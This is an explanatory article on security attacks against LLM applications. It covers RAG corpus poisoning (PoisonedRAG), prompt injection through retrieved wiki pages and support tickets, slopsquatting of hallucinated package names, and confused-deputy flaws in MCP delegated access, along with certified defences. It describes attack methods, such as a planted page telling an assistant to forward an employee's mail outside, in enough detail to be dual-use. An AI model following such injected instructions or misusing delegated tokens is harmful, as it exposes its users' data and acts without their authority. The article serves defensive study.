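# Attacks on LLM applications through retrieval, invented package names and delegated access

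## How LLM applications take in documents, install packages and use permissions

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and responds with text. An LLM application is software that passes text to such a model and uses the output to answer questions, write code or act. If the software lets the model choose and run tool calls, such as shell commands, web requests or emails, the application is an agent. These applications depend on things outside the model. They need documents because training data stops at some date and rarely includes a company's private files. They need other people's software because few useful scripts run without it, and they need permission to open a calendar or send a message. An attacker who controls any of these inputs can change what the application does without changing the model.

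In a hypothetical company, staff use an internal assistant that answers questions from company documents, writes small scripts and sends email for whoever is asking. An employee asks it how much the travel policy allows for a hotel. She then asks it to turn a folder of expense spreadsheets into a chart, and after that to email the chart to her manager.

### From document to answer

The assistant answers the hotel question using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a collection of documents, called the corpus, and adds the relevant ones to the model's prompt before the model answers. AWS's *How it works*, a guide to Amazon's hosted RAG service, divides the process into a preparation phase and a runtime phase.

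Preparation starts with ingest, when the software copies in documents from the company wiki, the shared drive and perhaps staff mailboxes. It then splits each document into chunks. In a similar product, described in OpenAI's guide *Retrieval*, chunks are 800 tokens long by default (a token is a word or part of one), and each overlaps the next by 400 tokens. With those settings, almost every sentence in a long file appears in two chunks, so one planted sentence can take up two places in the results. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that chunks with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A vector index stores the embeddings, along with a pointer from each chunk to its source document.

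At runtime the software embeds the question too, and a component called the retriever scores the stored chunks against it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a text $T_i$ for a question $Q$ as

$$S(Q, T_i) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T_i))$$

$f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders that produce the embeddings for questions and texts (some retrievers use one encoder for both), and $Sim$ is a measure of closeness such as cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two embeddings when they are treated as arrows. The retriever returns the $k$ texts with the highest scores, called the top-k. OpenAI's service returns at most 10 by default, and the developer can raise this limit to 50. The application adds those texts to the prompt with the employee's question and the developer's instructions, and the model generates an answer from the full prompt.

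The score measures only similarity of meaning. In an OpenAI example, the question is "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question but scores 65% on semantic similarity, while a sentence about eating a moon cake shares more words than any other candidate and scores 28%. A sentence dating the landing to 1971 would presumably score about as well as the true one, since the calculation doesn't check dates or authorship. Developers can set a minimum score, combine semantic and keyword matching, or filter by labels attached to each file. A label for "pages only the finance team can edit" would help a good deal with the travel-policy question, but someone at the company has to create it and keep it accurate.

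Outsiders get into this pipeline mostly at ingest. If the corpus comes from Wikipedia, an attacker can edit the articles. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier, deliberately conservative estimate that malicious edits could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. If the corpus comes from the open web, an attacker can post a false news story or host a website. Insiders can add text to a private corpus, and in the invented company they include every employee with a wiki account. If the assistant also indexes mailboxes, anyone who knows a staff address can add text to the corpus by emailing it.

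Someone who can edit a source document doesn't need access to the index to change what the application retrieves. According to AWS's *Knowledge bases for Amazon Bedrock*, Amazon's service fetches documents from wherever the customer keeps them and keeps the vector database in sync with that source, so an edit to a wiki page automatically reaches the corpus. Fewer people can change the text after ingestion, because changing the chunks, embeddings or stored index directly requires an administrator's credentials or a break-in. When a user asks a question, their wording affects which chunks are retrieved, and the developer controls the prompt template. But text that an attacker planted at ingestion passes through all of these stages and enters the prompt as ordinary reference material. Removing it may not take effect immediately, since search results in OpenAI's product can include content from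 a deleted file for a short period.

### What happens when a package installs

To make the chart, the assistant writes a short Python script that uses a plotting package, then runs an install command containing the package's name. The installer looks up the name in a package registry, a public store of installable software. The main registry is PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. The installer downloads whatever files the registry lists under that name, along with any packages they depend on. Ordinarily, the name is the only link between the package the assistant intended and the code it installs.

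Package names go to whoever registers them first. *PEP 541* (Langa, 2017), PyPI's policy on names, describes the registry as a single flat namespace where any user can upload packages. A stranger who registers the name of a well-known project developed elsewhere keeps that name, even if the stranger's own project is obscure. Any npm user can also publish a public package. npm's *About public packages* distinguishes unscoped names, which share one global namespace, from scoped names, which start with the name of the owner's account or organisation. Only a scoped name therefore shows which account published the package.

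Package registries place some limits on names. PyPI's maintainers block certain names for security reasons and remove malware and empty placeholder packages. npm refuses some new names that are too similar to existing ones, and its *New package moniker rules* gives the example of a developer who has to move a rejected package under a scoped name. npm also bans squatting, which means registering a name only to reserve it. However, according to npm's *Dispute Resolution*, staff do not proactively scan for squatted packages, and a package counts as squatted only if it has no genuine function. These rules mostly protect names that resemble popular packages or that somebody complains about, so they give little protection to a plausible, unused name that doesn't resemble an existing one.

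Coding models sometimes generate code that recommends or refers to a package that does not exist, which *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) calls package hallucination. An attacker can put programming questions to the same models that developers use, note which suggested packages are missing from the registry, and register one of those names with malicious code inside. This is called slopsquatting. Looking up the name before installing catches the invention only until the attacker registers it. After that, the lookup succeeds, but as Spracklen and colleagues point out, a package's presence in an open registry is no evidence that it is safe.

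Installing a package can also run its code. The documentation for Python's standard installer, pip's *Secure installs*, says that a default install "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* explains that some packages arrive as source code, which pip builds by running the publisher's program with the user's permissions. Pre-built archives (wheels) skip the build, and pip has a setting that accepts only wheels. Even with that setting, package code runs when a script imports the package, and a package can install files that Python executes every time it starts. In March 2026 a malicious release of litellm, a genuine Python package, used such a start-up file to send cloud credentials to an attacker, without victims having to import anything.

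npm has recently tightened its defaults. Version 12, which became generally available in July 2026, no longer runs the install scripts of a project's dependencies unless the project explicitly allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Spracklen and colleagues wrote before that change and assumed that a hostile package could execute code on installation. The new default makes that harder for JavaScript, though how much it protects the invented company is less clear, because its assistant installs packages in order to use them and their code runs as soon as a script loads them.

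### Whose permissions the assistant uses

To mail the chart, the assistant needs a mail service to accept its request. Authentication establishes who is making the request, and authorisation decides what that party may do. The caller is usually obvious when it is an ordinary program. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, argues in *Addressing what’s next in securing enterprise AI* (2026) that when agents make requests, a service has to work out who authorised an action, through what chain of intermediaries and with what limits.

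Those intermediaries increasingly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to data sources such as files and databases, tools such as search engines, and workflows such as specialised prompts. The assistant contains an MCP client and reaches each of these through an MCP server. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that a typical deployment has more than two parties: a user, a host application, and one or more clients and servers, possibly in different organisations.

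Permission travels between them as an access token, a credential that lets its holder call a service. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the current specification for servers reached over the web, the sequence runs roughly like this:

1. The client calls the server without a token. The server refuses with status code 401 and indicates where to find its authorisation server, the system that issues tokens.
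2. The client opens a browser page there, naming the MCP server it wants to use. The employee approves the request.
3. The authorisation server issues a token, and the client attaches it to every later request.

A token is limited by its scope and its audience. The scope determines what the client can do with the token. With the scope `files:read`, the client can open the travel policy, but if it tries to change the policy, the server returns status code 403 and a note that the request needs `files:write`. The client can then ask the employee for the wider permission. The audience is the server that the token is meant for, and MCP servers must reject tokens meant for any other recipient. A token that the authorisation server issued for the file server is therefore not valid at the mail server. Authorisation is optional in MCP, so these rules apply only to implementations that adopt it. Servers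 that run as local programs and exchange text directly with the client take their credentials from the environment they run in instead.

The company also has to choose whose token the assistant uses. It can give the assistant a service account, an identity that belongs to the application and has the same permissions whoever is asking. Or the assistant can act with permissions the employee has delegated to it. An older revision of the standard, Model Context Protocol (2025), describes delegation as a login that produces a token identifying the individual employee.

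Both service accounts and delegated access carry risks. A service account that serves the whole staff must be able to read everything any employee might ask about, including salaries, so the assistant's own code has to stop an intern from seeing the payroll. Delegation limits the assistant to what the employee could open herself, but within those limits it can still act in her name, including by sending mail. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends choosing between them according to the stakes. A narrow service account may be enough for an agent that reads a public list of questions and answers, while an agent that triggers payments needs delegation and a human decision before anything irreversible. In both arrangements, the token shows that the assistant may send mail but not why it is sending a particular message. This makes it possible to exploit the assistant as a confused deputy, a program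 tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

### False evidence and hostile instructions

A poisoned document is one an attacker places in the corpus to change what the system answers or does. It can work in two different ways.

A retrieved document can state a falsehood that the model repeats as fact. Suppose someone edits a wiki page to double the stated hotel limit. The retriever finds the page, and the model gives the employee the wrong limit. Zou and colleagues give the example of a system that answers "Tim Cook" when a user asks who runs OpenAI. The model is still following its instructions, because RAG is designed to make it answer from retrieved text.

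The document can instead contain an instruction that the model follows. The wiki page might give the correct hotel limit, then tell the assistant to forward the employee's recent messages to an outside address. This is called prompt injection, in which a model follows text in its input as an instruction although its user did not give it. It works because the employee's question, the developer's directions and the retrieved pages all reach the model as text in one prompt, and the model has to infer which parts carry authority.

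Zou and colleagues saw two weaknesses in prompt injection as an attack on RAG. Existing injections were not designed for the retriever, so they might never reach the prompt, and instructions are easier to detect than plain false statements. The retrieval weakness looks incidental, since an attacker can surround an instruction with text that matches the expected question. The detection weakness is more fundamental, because a filter that looks for commands would not stop a page with a wrong number on it. Comparing the page with other sources might expose the wrong number, but it would not catch a command on a page whose facts are all correct.

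Falsehoods and instructions also differ in the damage they can do. A falsehood does harm when somebody relies on the answer. An instruction can misuse any tools and tokens the application has. In a system that only answers questions, it can do little more damage than a falsehood, but the invented assistant has access to a mailbox and a shell. With agents, a falsehood can also lead to an action. If a page claims that company charts require a particular package, an assistant that relies on that claim may install the package, even though the page contains no command.

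Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal under the study's own scoring rule. Zou and colleagues count a success when a target question gets the attacker's chosen answer. A study of prompt injection might count one when an email is actually sent, so a 90% rate on one measure can't be directly compared with a 90% rate on the other.

### Kinds of evidence

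There are five kinds of evidence about these attacks. Theoretical analysis can prove that a design permits an attack, or rules it out under stated assumptions, but can't establish how often anyone will try it. Controlled experiments measure how often an attack works and which component makes the difference, but only on the corpus and questions the researchers chose. Product tests show whether one version of a deployed system resisted an attack on one date, though outsiders can seldom see why. Researchers can also check public registries to see which package names people have registered and how often each package is downloaded, though some downloads come from automated scanners. Only incident reports can show harm to real victims, but companies disclose selectively and some attacks go unnoticed, so a short list of incidents is weak evidence that attacks are rare.

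## What a poisoned document must achieve, and what can be guaranteed against it

To change an answer, a planted document has to reach the model's prompt and then steer the model to the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues formalised these requirements in an attack called PoisonedRAG, and later work on attacks and defences largely reuses their formulation.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

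The attacker picks $M$ target questions $Q_1, \dots, Q_M$ and a false answer $R_i$ for each. For every question the attacker adds $N$ texts to the corpus $\mathcal{D}$, and $\Gamma$ is the set of all the added texts. $\mathcal{E}(Q_i; \mathcal{D} \cup \Gamma)$ stands for the $k$ texts that the retriever returns for $Q_i$ from the enlarged corpus. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\big(LLM(Q_i;\ \mathcal{E}(Q_i; \mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)) = R_i\big)$$

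where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise. The quantity to maximise is simply the attack success rate over the target questions.

Nobody in the attacker's position can solve this directly. Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who can add texts but can't read the corpus or query the model. Even with the model's weights, a gradient search would be expensive, and a text tuned to one model might not work on another. They therefore replaced the problem with two conditions on each text $P$:

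- **Retrieval condition:** $P$ must be among the $k$ texts that the retriever returns for $Q$.
- **Generation condition:** the model must answer $R$ when $P$ is the only text it has to work from.

Zou and colleagues call both conditions necessary. The first is strictly necessary, since a text that never enters the prompt has no effect. The second is closer to a good rule of thumb. A text that misleads the model alone will probably also do so alongside other texts, but two texts might mislead it together when neither would alone.

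A document that meets one condition can fail the other. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, so a copy of it is almost sure to be in the top-k, but it contains no answer for the model to repeat. A fluent false passage contains an answer but may score lower than the genuine passages. On Natural Questions, a set of search questions with a Wikipedia corpus, about half of such passages reached the top five. On HotpotQA, another Wikipedia set, nearly all of them did, so the conflict between the conditions depends on the corpus and the questions.

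PoisonedRAG deals with the conflict by joining two pieces of text, $P = S \oplus I$. The attacker first has a language model write $I$, a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer, and generates another if a model reading only $I$ doesn't give that answer. The attacker then puts $S$ in front to raise the similarity score without spoiling the effect of $I$.

An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever (the black-box setting) uses the target question as $S$. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters (the white-box setting) starts from the question and changes its words to maximise $Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S \oplus I))$. White-box access is realistic, since some products use encoders that anyone can download, as Nvidia's ChatRTX does by default. But keeping the encoder secret is a weak defence, because white-box access adds little. On Natural Questions it raised the attacker's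 share of the retrieved texts from 96% to 100%, and the word changes sometimes seem to damage the passage's meaning.

### How much of the prompt the attacker controls

Suppose the retriever returns the top $k = 5$ passages, and the five best clean passages for a question score 0.82, 0.79, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.66. If the attacker inserts one text that scores 0.85, it ranks first and the passage at 0.66 drops out. The model then receives the attacker's text along with four clean passages that contradict it. If the attacker instead inserts five texts that score between 0.83 and 0.87, all five clean passages drop out and the model receives only the attacker's texts.

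This calculation doesn't depend on the number of clean documents in the corpus. Zou and colleagues attacked corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, but an inserted text only has to beat the fifth-best score. Their default setting is $N = 5$ and $k = 5$, so the 96% share above means that the attacker supplied 4.8 of the five passages on average. Their high success rates therefore mostly measure how a model answers when it is given almost no correct evidence. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShieldRAG* that, for three different attacks, the poisoned fraction of the top five rose roughly in proportion to the number of texts inserted.

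### Voting over isolated passages

Ordinary RAG puts all $k$ passages into one prompt, where a single bad passage can change the whole answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a defence called RobustRAG that isolates the passages from one another. In its simplest form, it queries the model separately with the question and each passage, then aggregates the answers. A poisoned passage can therefore corrupt only the answer generated from it.

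For a multiple-choice question, aggregation can be a majority vote. Let the right answer have $a$ votes before the attack and the runner-up $b$. In the worst case, the attacker replaces $m$ passages that voted for the right answer with $m$ that vote for the runner-up. The right answer still wins if $a - m > b + m$, or

$$a - b > 2m$$

Suppose eight of ten passages support the right answer, one supports a wrong answer and one is irrelevant. If the attacker replaces three passages, the right answer still wins by 5 votes to 4, but with four replaced it can lose by 4 to 5.

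Xiang and colleagues count votes slightly differently. They assume the attacker's insertions push out the $m$ lowest-ranked passages, so they count votes among the $k - m$ that remain and require a margin greater than $m$. This gives the same result as the formula above if every displaced passage had voted for the right answer. Otherwise, it can guarantee answers that the formula cannot. In the example with four insertions, if the wrong vote and the irrelevant passage were both in the bottom four, the right answer would still win by 6 votes to 4.

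This argument holds whatever the poisoned passages contain, instructions as well as falsehoods, and even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. Testing against known attacks can't establish that, because a better attack may appear later. But the guarantee covers only the final answer. If the isolated model calls had access to tools, one poisoned passage could trigger an email before any vote took place.

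Free text is harder to vote on, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are different strings. RobustRAG has two methods for this:

- **Keyword aggregation** extracts the keywords from each isolated answer, counts how many answers contain each one, and keeps those that reach a threshold. The model then answers the question again from the surviving keywords alone. If the threshold is 2 and the attacker controls one passage, a word that appears only in that passage's answer can't survive. The attacker can still rescue a word that appears in exactly one clean answer, so the proof has to check every combination of such borderline words.
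- **Decoding aggregation** builds the answer one token at a time. It adds up the probabilities that the isolated calls assign to each possible next token. A probability can't exceed 1, so $m$ passages can change the gap between two tokens by at most $m$. If the gap is too small to be safe, the system can fall back on the token that the model would choose without any documents.

In both methods, the certification procedure works out every answer the attacker could force and reports the quality of the worst one. It needs the clean passages and the correct answer, so it can measure robustness on a test set but can't guarantee an individual answer in a deployed system. With one malicious passage in ten, Xiang and colleagues certified 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer ones, depending on the model, dataset and method.

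### Removing passages that contradict the majority

A few keywords are a poor basis for a long answer, so *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) generates a separate answer from each passage, but uses these answers only to decide which passages to keep. A second model, trained to detect contradictions, compares every pair of answers. The software then builds a graph in which passages are points and a line joins any two whose answers contradict each other. It finds the largest set of passages with no lines between them (a maximum independent set), choosing the set with the higher-ranked passages if several tie. The main model then answers from the full text of that set.

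If the contradiction checker never makes a mistake and fewer than half of the $k$ retrieved passages are malicious ($m < k/2$), the largest consistent set is exactly the clean passages. The $k - m$ clean passages agree with each other, so they form a consistent set. Every malicious passage contradicts every clean one, so a consistent set that contains a malicious passage has at most $m$ members, which is fewer than $k - m$.

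Real checkers make mistakes, and the theorem that allows for them asks for more. It requires $m \le k/5$, a large enough $k$, and errors that occur independently for each pair. Write $c = k - m$ for the number of clean passages. The checker must wrongly report a contradiction between two clean answers with probability below $\mu/c$, for some constant $\mu$ under one half. It must miss a real contradiction between a clean and a malicious answer with probability below

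$$\frac{(1-\mu)c - 1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,c}$$

where $\delta$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The chance that a malicious passage gets into the chosen set then shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows.

For $k = 15$, $m = 3$ and $\mu = 1/4$, these limits are about 2% for false contradictions and 25% for missed ones. The checker that Shen and colleagues used scores about 91% on a standard benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those scores include other kinds of error, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't suggest that the checker meets the limits. The limit on false contradictions also gets stricter as $k$ increases, and the theorem needs a large $k$. Simulations are more encouraging. With 5% false contradictions and 20% or 40% missed ones, the chance of selecting a malicious passage stayed near zero with up to about three malicious passages in ten, or seven in twenty.

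The simulations also assume that errors are independent, but an attacker has reason to make them correlated. Shen and colleagues found that the checker rarely detects a conflict between "A" and "A or B", so a malicious passage that leads to the second answer could avoid being flagged as conflicting with any of the clean passages. When they tested this, a top-ranked malicious passage survived selection more often, but overall accuracy didn't fall because the hedged wording was also less persuasive.

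Finding the largest consistent set takes too long when there are many passages, so a second version samples small groups, choosing higher-ranked passages more often, and compares the answers from the groups. With groups of two and a simple-majority requirement, the guarantee holds only if the attacker's passages have less than about 29% of the total weight. Under the weights used in the experiments with 50 passages, the 38 lowest-ranked passages together fall below that limit, but the top four together exceed it.

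This is good protection only if a document's rank indicates its reliability. Shen and colleagues argue that it does in web search, where engines have spent two decades resisting manipulation. Xiang and colleagues refuse to rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it. Their caution seems right for a company's vector index, since PoisonedRAG gets its documents to the top by copying the question into them.

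*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a weaker guarantee. Its method forms every subset of $n$ retrieved passages, looks for the region of embedding space where most subsets lie, and passes on a combined embedding from there. If more than half of the subsets are clean, poisoning can move that embedding only a limited distance. With ten passages taken in pairs, this condition allows two poisoned passages (28 clean pairs out of 45) but not three (21 out of 45). The guarantee doesn't ensure a correct answer, because a false date or price may barely change a text's embedding.

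### Do the premises hold?

All these guarantees assume that the attacker controls only a minority of the retrieved passages. Xiang and colleagues say that useful clean passages must outnumber malicious ones, since otherwise even a person couldn't find the right answer from the passages alone. The certified robustness of their defense falls to zero when the attacker controls five of the ten passages. They consider a small number of malicious passages realistic for web search, where an attacker would have to push several sites into the top results to control more.

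The assumption is much weaker for a company wiki, where someone who can add one page can usually add five. The formula also counts passages, not authors or documents. When chunks overlap, one planted sentence can appear in two passages and so count as two votes, and a long page can count as many more. Retrieving more passages raises the number the attacker needs, but Xiang and colleagues saw smaller gains beyond ten because lower-ranked passages contain less relevant information. Limiting each source to one vote would help where the system can identify sources reliably. Defences can also try to reduce $m$ before the vote, and *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) includes a sufficient condition for robustness at the retrieval stage.

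Isolation also depends on one passage being enough to answer the question. Suppose one wiki page gives a hotel limit for each band of cities, and another lists the cities in each band. Neither page alone gives the limit for Lisbon, so the isolated calls return "I don't know" and there is nothing to vote on. ReliabilityRAG would have the same problem, because in its experiments it discards passages that produce that response before building the graph.

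RobustRAG can put neighbouring passages into groups, but this leaves fewer votes. Ten passages in groups of three give only four votes, and even if all four agree, the answer isn't guaranteed against two corrupted groups. Grouping also helps only if the two pages land in the same group. Xiang and colleagues studied only questions that a single passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder ones into simpler questions first.

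The right answer may also have few votes before any attack. Shen and colleagues found that, on average, 19%, 26% and 31% of the Google Search results for their three question sets contained the correct answer word for word. Other results may have given it in different words, but at these rates a search that returns ten passages provides about two or three votes for the right answer. If no other answer has any votes and an attacker replaces one of the supporting passages, a right answer with three votes still wins by two to one, but one with two votes can end in a tie. For their tests with several malicious passages, Shen and colleagues replaced the irrelevant results with rephrased copies of relevant ones, which made the conditions much more favourable to the defence than an ordinary search.

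In some corpora the clean majority is wrong. If a company changes its hotel limit but updates only one page out of six, a majority vote will return the old limit, even if someone adds another page with the new one. Agreement between passages can also be a sign of an attack. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, built a detector that raises an alarm when the same influential words recur across retrieved passages. It doesn't distinguish honest agreement from coordinated lies. On 17 clean sets in which at least three passages supported the correct answer, its false alarm rate was 39%, compared with 13% on ordinary clean results.

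## How delegated access fails by design

Voting over retrieved passages can protect an answer, but it doesn't limit what an agent may do once a passage has misled it. The agent's permissions and the checks that other services make on its requests set that limit. Those checks have several design flaws that anyone can find by reading a protocol or tracing a request on paper.

### The compiler and the billing file

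The standard account of the problem, Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), is decades older than LLMs. It describes something that happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler could save debugging output in a file that the user named. It also kept a file of statistics in its own directory, recording how people used the programming language. To let the compiler write the statistics, Tymshare gave it permission to write any file in that directory.

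The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler had a licence to write to the directory, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing file.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources", the user and the licence. The user had no permission to write the billing file, but the compiler did, and it had no means of telling the operating system which authority it was relying on for a particular write. An attack on the invented company's assistant has the same parts:

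| Part | Tymshare's compiler | The company's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The agent |
| Authority | A licence to write any file in its directory | Tokens for mail, files and other services |
| Trick | A user names the billing file as the output file | A wiki page tells the agent to forward messages to an outsider |
| Missing check | Whether the user could write that file | Whether the employee asked for that message |

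Checking file names would not have fixed the compiler, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and a rule against the billing file would have left every other sensitive file exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and permit its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

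*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways agents differ from Hardy's case. A model's decisions depend on its prompt and vary from run to run. Authority is spread across users, operators, sub-agents and services. The hostile request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's response. The first difference seems the most serious. Tymshare's compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each, whereas in an agent one model chooses every call.

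Writers also use "confused deputy" for two different situations. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it as an action on a target $s_{target}$ for which

$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R$$

where $R$ is the set of permitted pairs. The agent may use the resource and the user may not, as at Tymshare. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) has a broader definition, in which injected content makes an agent use its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal. An employee whose assistant forwards her own messages to a stranger fits only the broader definition, because she has permission to send them. Comparing the request with the user's permissions would therefore catch the first situation and miss the second.

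### A consent that a second client inherits

The Model Context Protocol's (MCP) *Security Best Practices* gives an example of a confused deputy in which no model is misled. The example appears in the guidance for version 2026-07-28 of the specification. That version is current, and Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, were still planning the next one in November.

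The example concerns a proxy, an MCP server that connects many clients to somebody else's service, such as a cloud drive. The drive's authorisation server may not let new clients register themselves, so the proxy registers once and uses the same client ID for every request. Clients then register with the proxy, which gives each of them an ID of its own. The proxy can tell the clients apart, but the drive's authorisation server sees only one. The attack goes like this:

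1. The employee connects her usual assistant to the drive through the proxy. The drive's authorisation server shows her a consent page, and she approves.
2. That server leaves a cookie in her browser, recording that she has approved the proxy's client ID.
3. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives an address under the attacker's control as the place to send the result.
4. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts an authorisation request for the new client, and she clicks on it.
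5. Her browser presents the cookie. The drive's server recognises the client ID and skips the consent page.
6. The proxy sends an authorisation code, which a client can exchange for a token, to the attacker's address.
7. The attacker exchanges the code for a token at the proxy and reaches the drive as the employee.

In the conference talk *Who's Driving?*, Inckot summarises the result as "Agent B inherits Agent A's consent". The drive's server had a valid consent for the client ID, but every client behind the proxy shared that ID. As at Tymshare, the component making the decision couldn't determine whose authority a request relied on.

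The attack needs four conditions: a fixed client ID, clients that can register themselves, a remembered consent, and a proxy that doesn't ask for consent separately for each client. The proxy's developer controls the last condition. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the proxy to obtain the user's consent for each self-registered client before it forwards anything to the other authorisation server. It also requires the consent page to name the client, the permissions requested and the address that will receive the tokens. If the proxy sets its own approval cookie before the employee approves, an attacker can bypass this page too.

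Version 2026-07-28 deprecates this kind of self-registration, known as dynamic client registration, and prefers clients that identify themselves by a web address where they publish their details. The attack still applies to proxies that support the old method. Changing the method alone probably wouldn't remove the flaw, since a proxy that accepted any web address could still present all its clients upstream as a single client. New rules also don't protect servers that haven't adopted them, and Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up.

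### Tokens at the wrong service

MCP servers often have to call other services. Suppose the employee's assistant uses a charting server that fetches spreadsheets from the company's file service. In the simplest design, the assistant gives the charting server its token for the file service, and the charting server forwards it. MCP's guidance calls this token passthrough, and the specification forbids it.

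The design contains two mistakes. The charting server accepts a token that the authorisation server issued for a different service, and it forwards that token unchanged. Everything works, so a developer may not notice a problem. But whoever runs the charting server now has a token that opens the employee's files, and the requests may appear under the wrong party in the file service's logs. A thief with a stolen file-service token could also use the charting server as a relay, since it doesn't check which service a token was issued for. The Coalition for Secure AI says forwarding tokens this way is the most common mistake its members see in production MCP deployments.

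Audience binding blocks this. MCP builds on OAuth, a widely used framework for delegated access, and takes the mechanism from an OAuth extension, RFC 8707. The extension, Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig's *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, defines a `resource` parameter. The client uses it to name the server it wants to reach, both when it asks the user for authorisation and when it collects the token. The authorisation server then records that server as the token's audience.

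The assistant now gets a token for the charting server. If the charting server forwards that token to the file service, the file service rejects it because the token's audience is the charting server. To fetch the spreadsheets, the charting server has to obtain a separate token as a client of the file service.

Restricting a token's audience depends on the authorisation server, the client and the MCP server. RFC 8707 says only that the authorisation server "should" restrict the audience, and MCP's rules note that some authorisation servers don't support the feature. Clients must send the parameter anyway, and MCP servers must reject a token unless its audience field names them or they can verify in some other way that it was meant for them. If the authorisation server ignores the parameter, a compliant MCP server may therefore have to refuse legitimate users, which would tempt its developer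 to switch the check off.

A token can also have several audiences, which weakens the protection. If the employee's token is valid at both the calendar and the contacts service, either service can take it and use it at the other. Each scope also applies at each service, so two scopes and two services make four combinations, including any that nobody intended. Campbell and colleagues encourage clients to name one resource per token. When one address hosts several customers, they also want the client to name the customer's part of it, so that a token for one customer's data fails at another's.

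Audience binding controls where a token works, but it doesn't limit what the rightful recipient does with it. In an example from Inckot, whose company sells a gateway for MCP traffic, a user asks for a summary of recent emails. The agent reads them through a mail server and then sends an email through the same server with the same token, whose audience is correct both times.

### Permissions that an application merges

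The proxy flaw and token passthrough are mistakes in handling credentials. An application can handle every credential correctly and still merge permissions that the company meant to keep apart.

When an assistant uses one broad service account for all its users, an intern could reach the payroll through it unless the assistant's own code prevents this. In principle, the remedy is to require that both the agent and the user have permission. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, a flaw of this general kind mixed data between Asana's customers in 2025.

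Requiring both permissions is harder when several people read the output. If a finance manager asks about salaries in a chat channel, the request passes the check, but an intern in the channel also sees the answer. The assistant would have to limit its answer to what every reader may see. Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Authorization* describes agents that act for several users with no way to enforce that limit.

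A shared search index can lose file permissions even if the application checks every live request. Indexing software reads a payroll folder using an account that can open it, perhaps weeks before an intern asks about pay. It stores the text in chunks without the folder's access rules, which remain in the file service. When the intern asks, the retriever searches the index, so the file service never receives a request that it could refuse.

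To preserve permissions, the pipeline has to copy each document's list of permitted readers onto every chunk, and the retriever has to filter by the current user before any text enters the prompt. Asking the model not to reveal restricted passages is a much weaker control, because an injected instruction can override that request. The copied lists also go out of date. If a manager removes someone from a project on Monday and the index refreshes its lists on Friday, that person can search the project's files for four more days. Filtering after ranking can also reduce answer quality. If the retriever picks the ten best chunks and then discards seven as forbidden, the model gets only three, even if other permitted chunks would have been useful.

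Text derived from restricted pages can also leak their contents. If the assistant summarises restricted pages and saves the summary to the wiki, the next ingestion processes it as an ordinary wiki page. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can also reveal new information by combining sources that the user is allowed to read individually. A calendar, a location history and an address book can together show a relationship that none of them records.

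The third fault is giving one agent tokens for several services. Lanyado, Dror and Oxenberg (2025) argue in *IdentityMesh* that such an agent merges identities that the services keep separate. In their main scenario, an attacker fills in a company's public contact form, which creates a support ticket containing hidden instructions. An employee asks her assistant to process the latest tickets. The assistant reads the ticket, collects internal documents from Notion and conversations from Slack, and publishes them in an issue on GitHub. Each service receives a valid request made under the account of an employee who has access.

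An agent with access to four services can carry information between them by 12 routes (four sources with three destinations each). Each service checks only its own requests, not the route the information takes. Hartman similarly argues in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* that each credential may follow the principle of least privilege while together they give an agent far more reach than any single service account.

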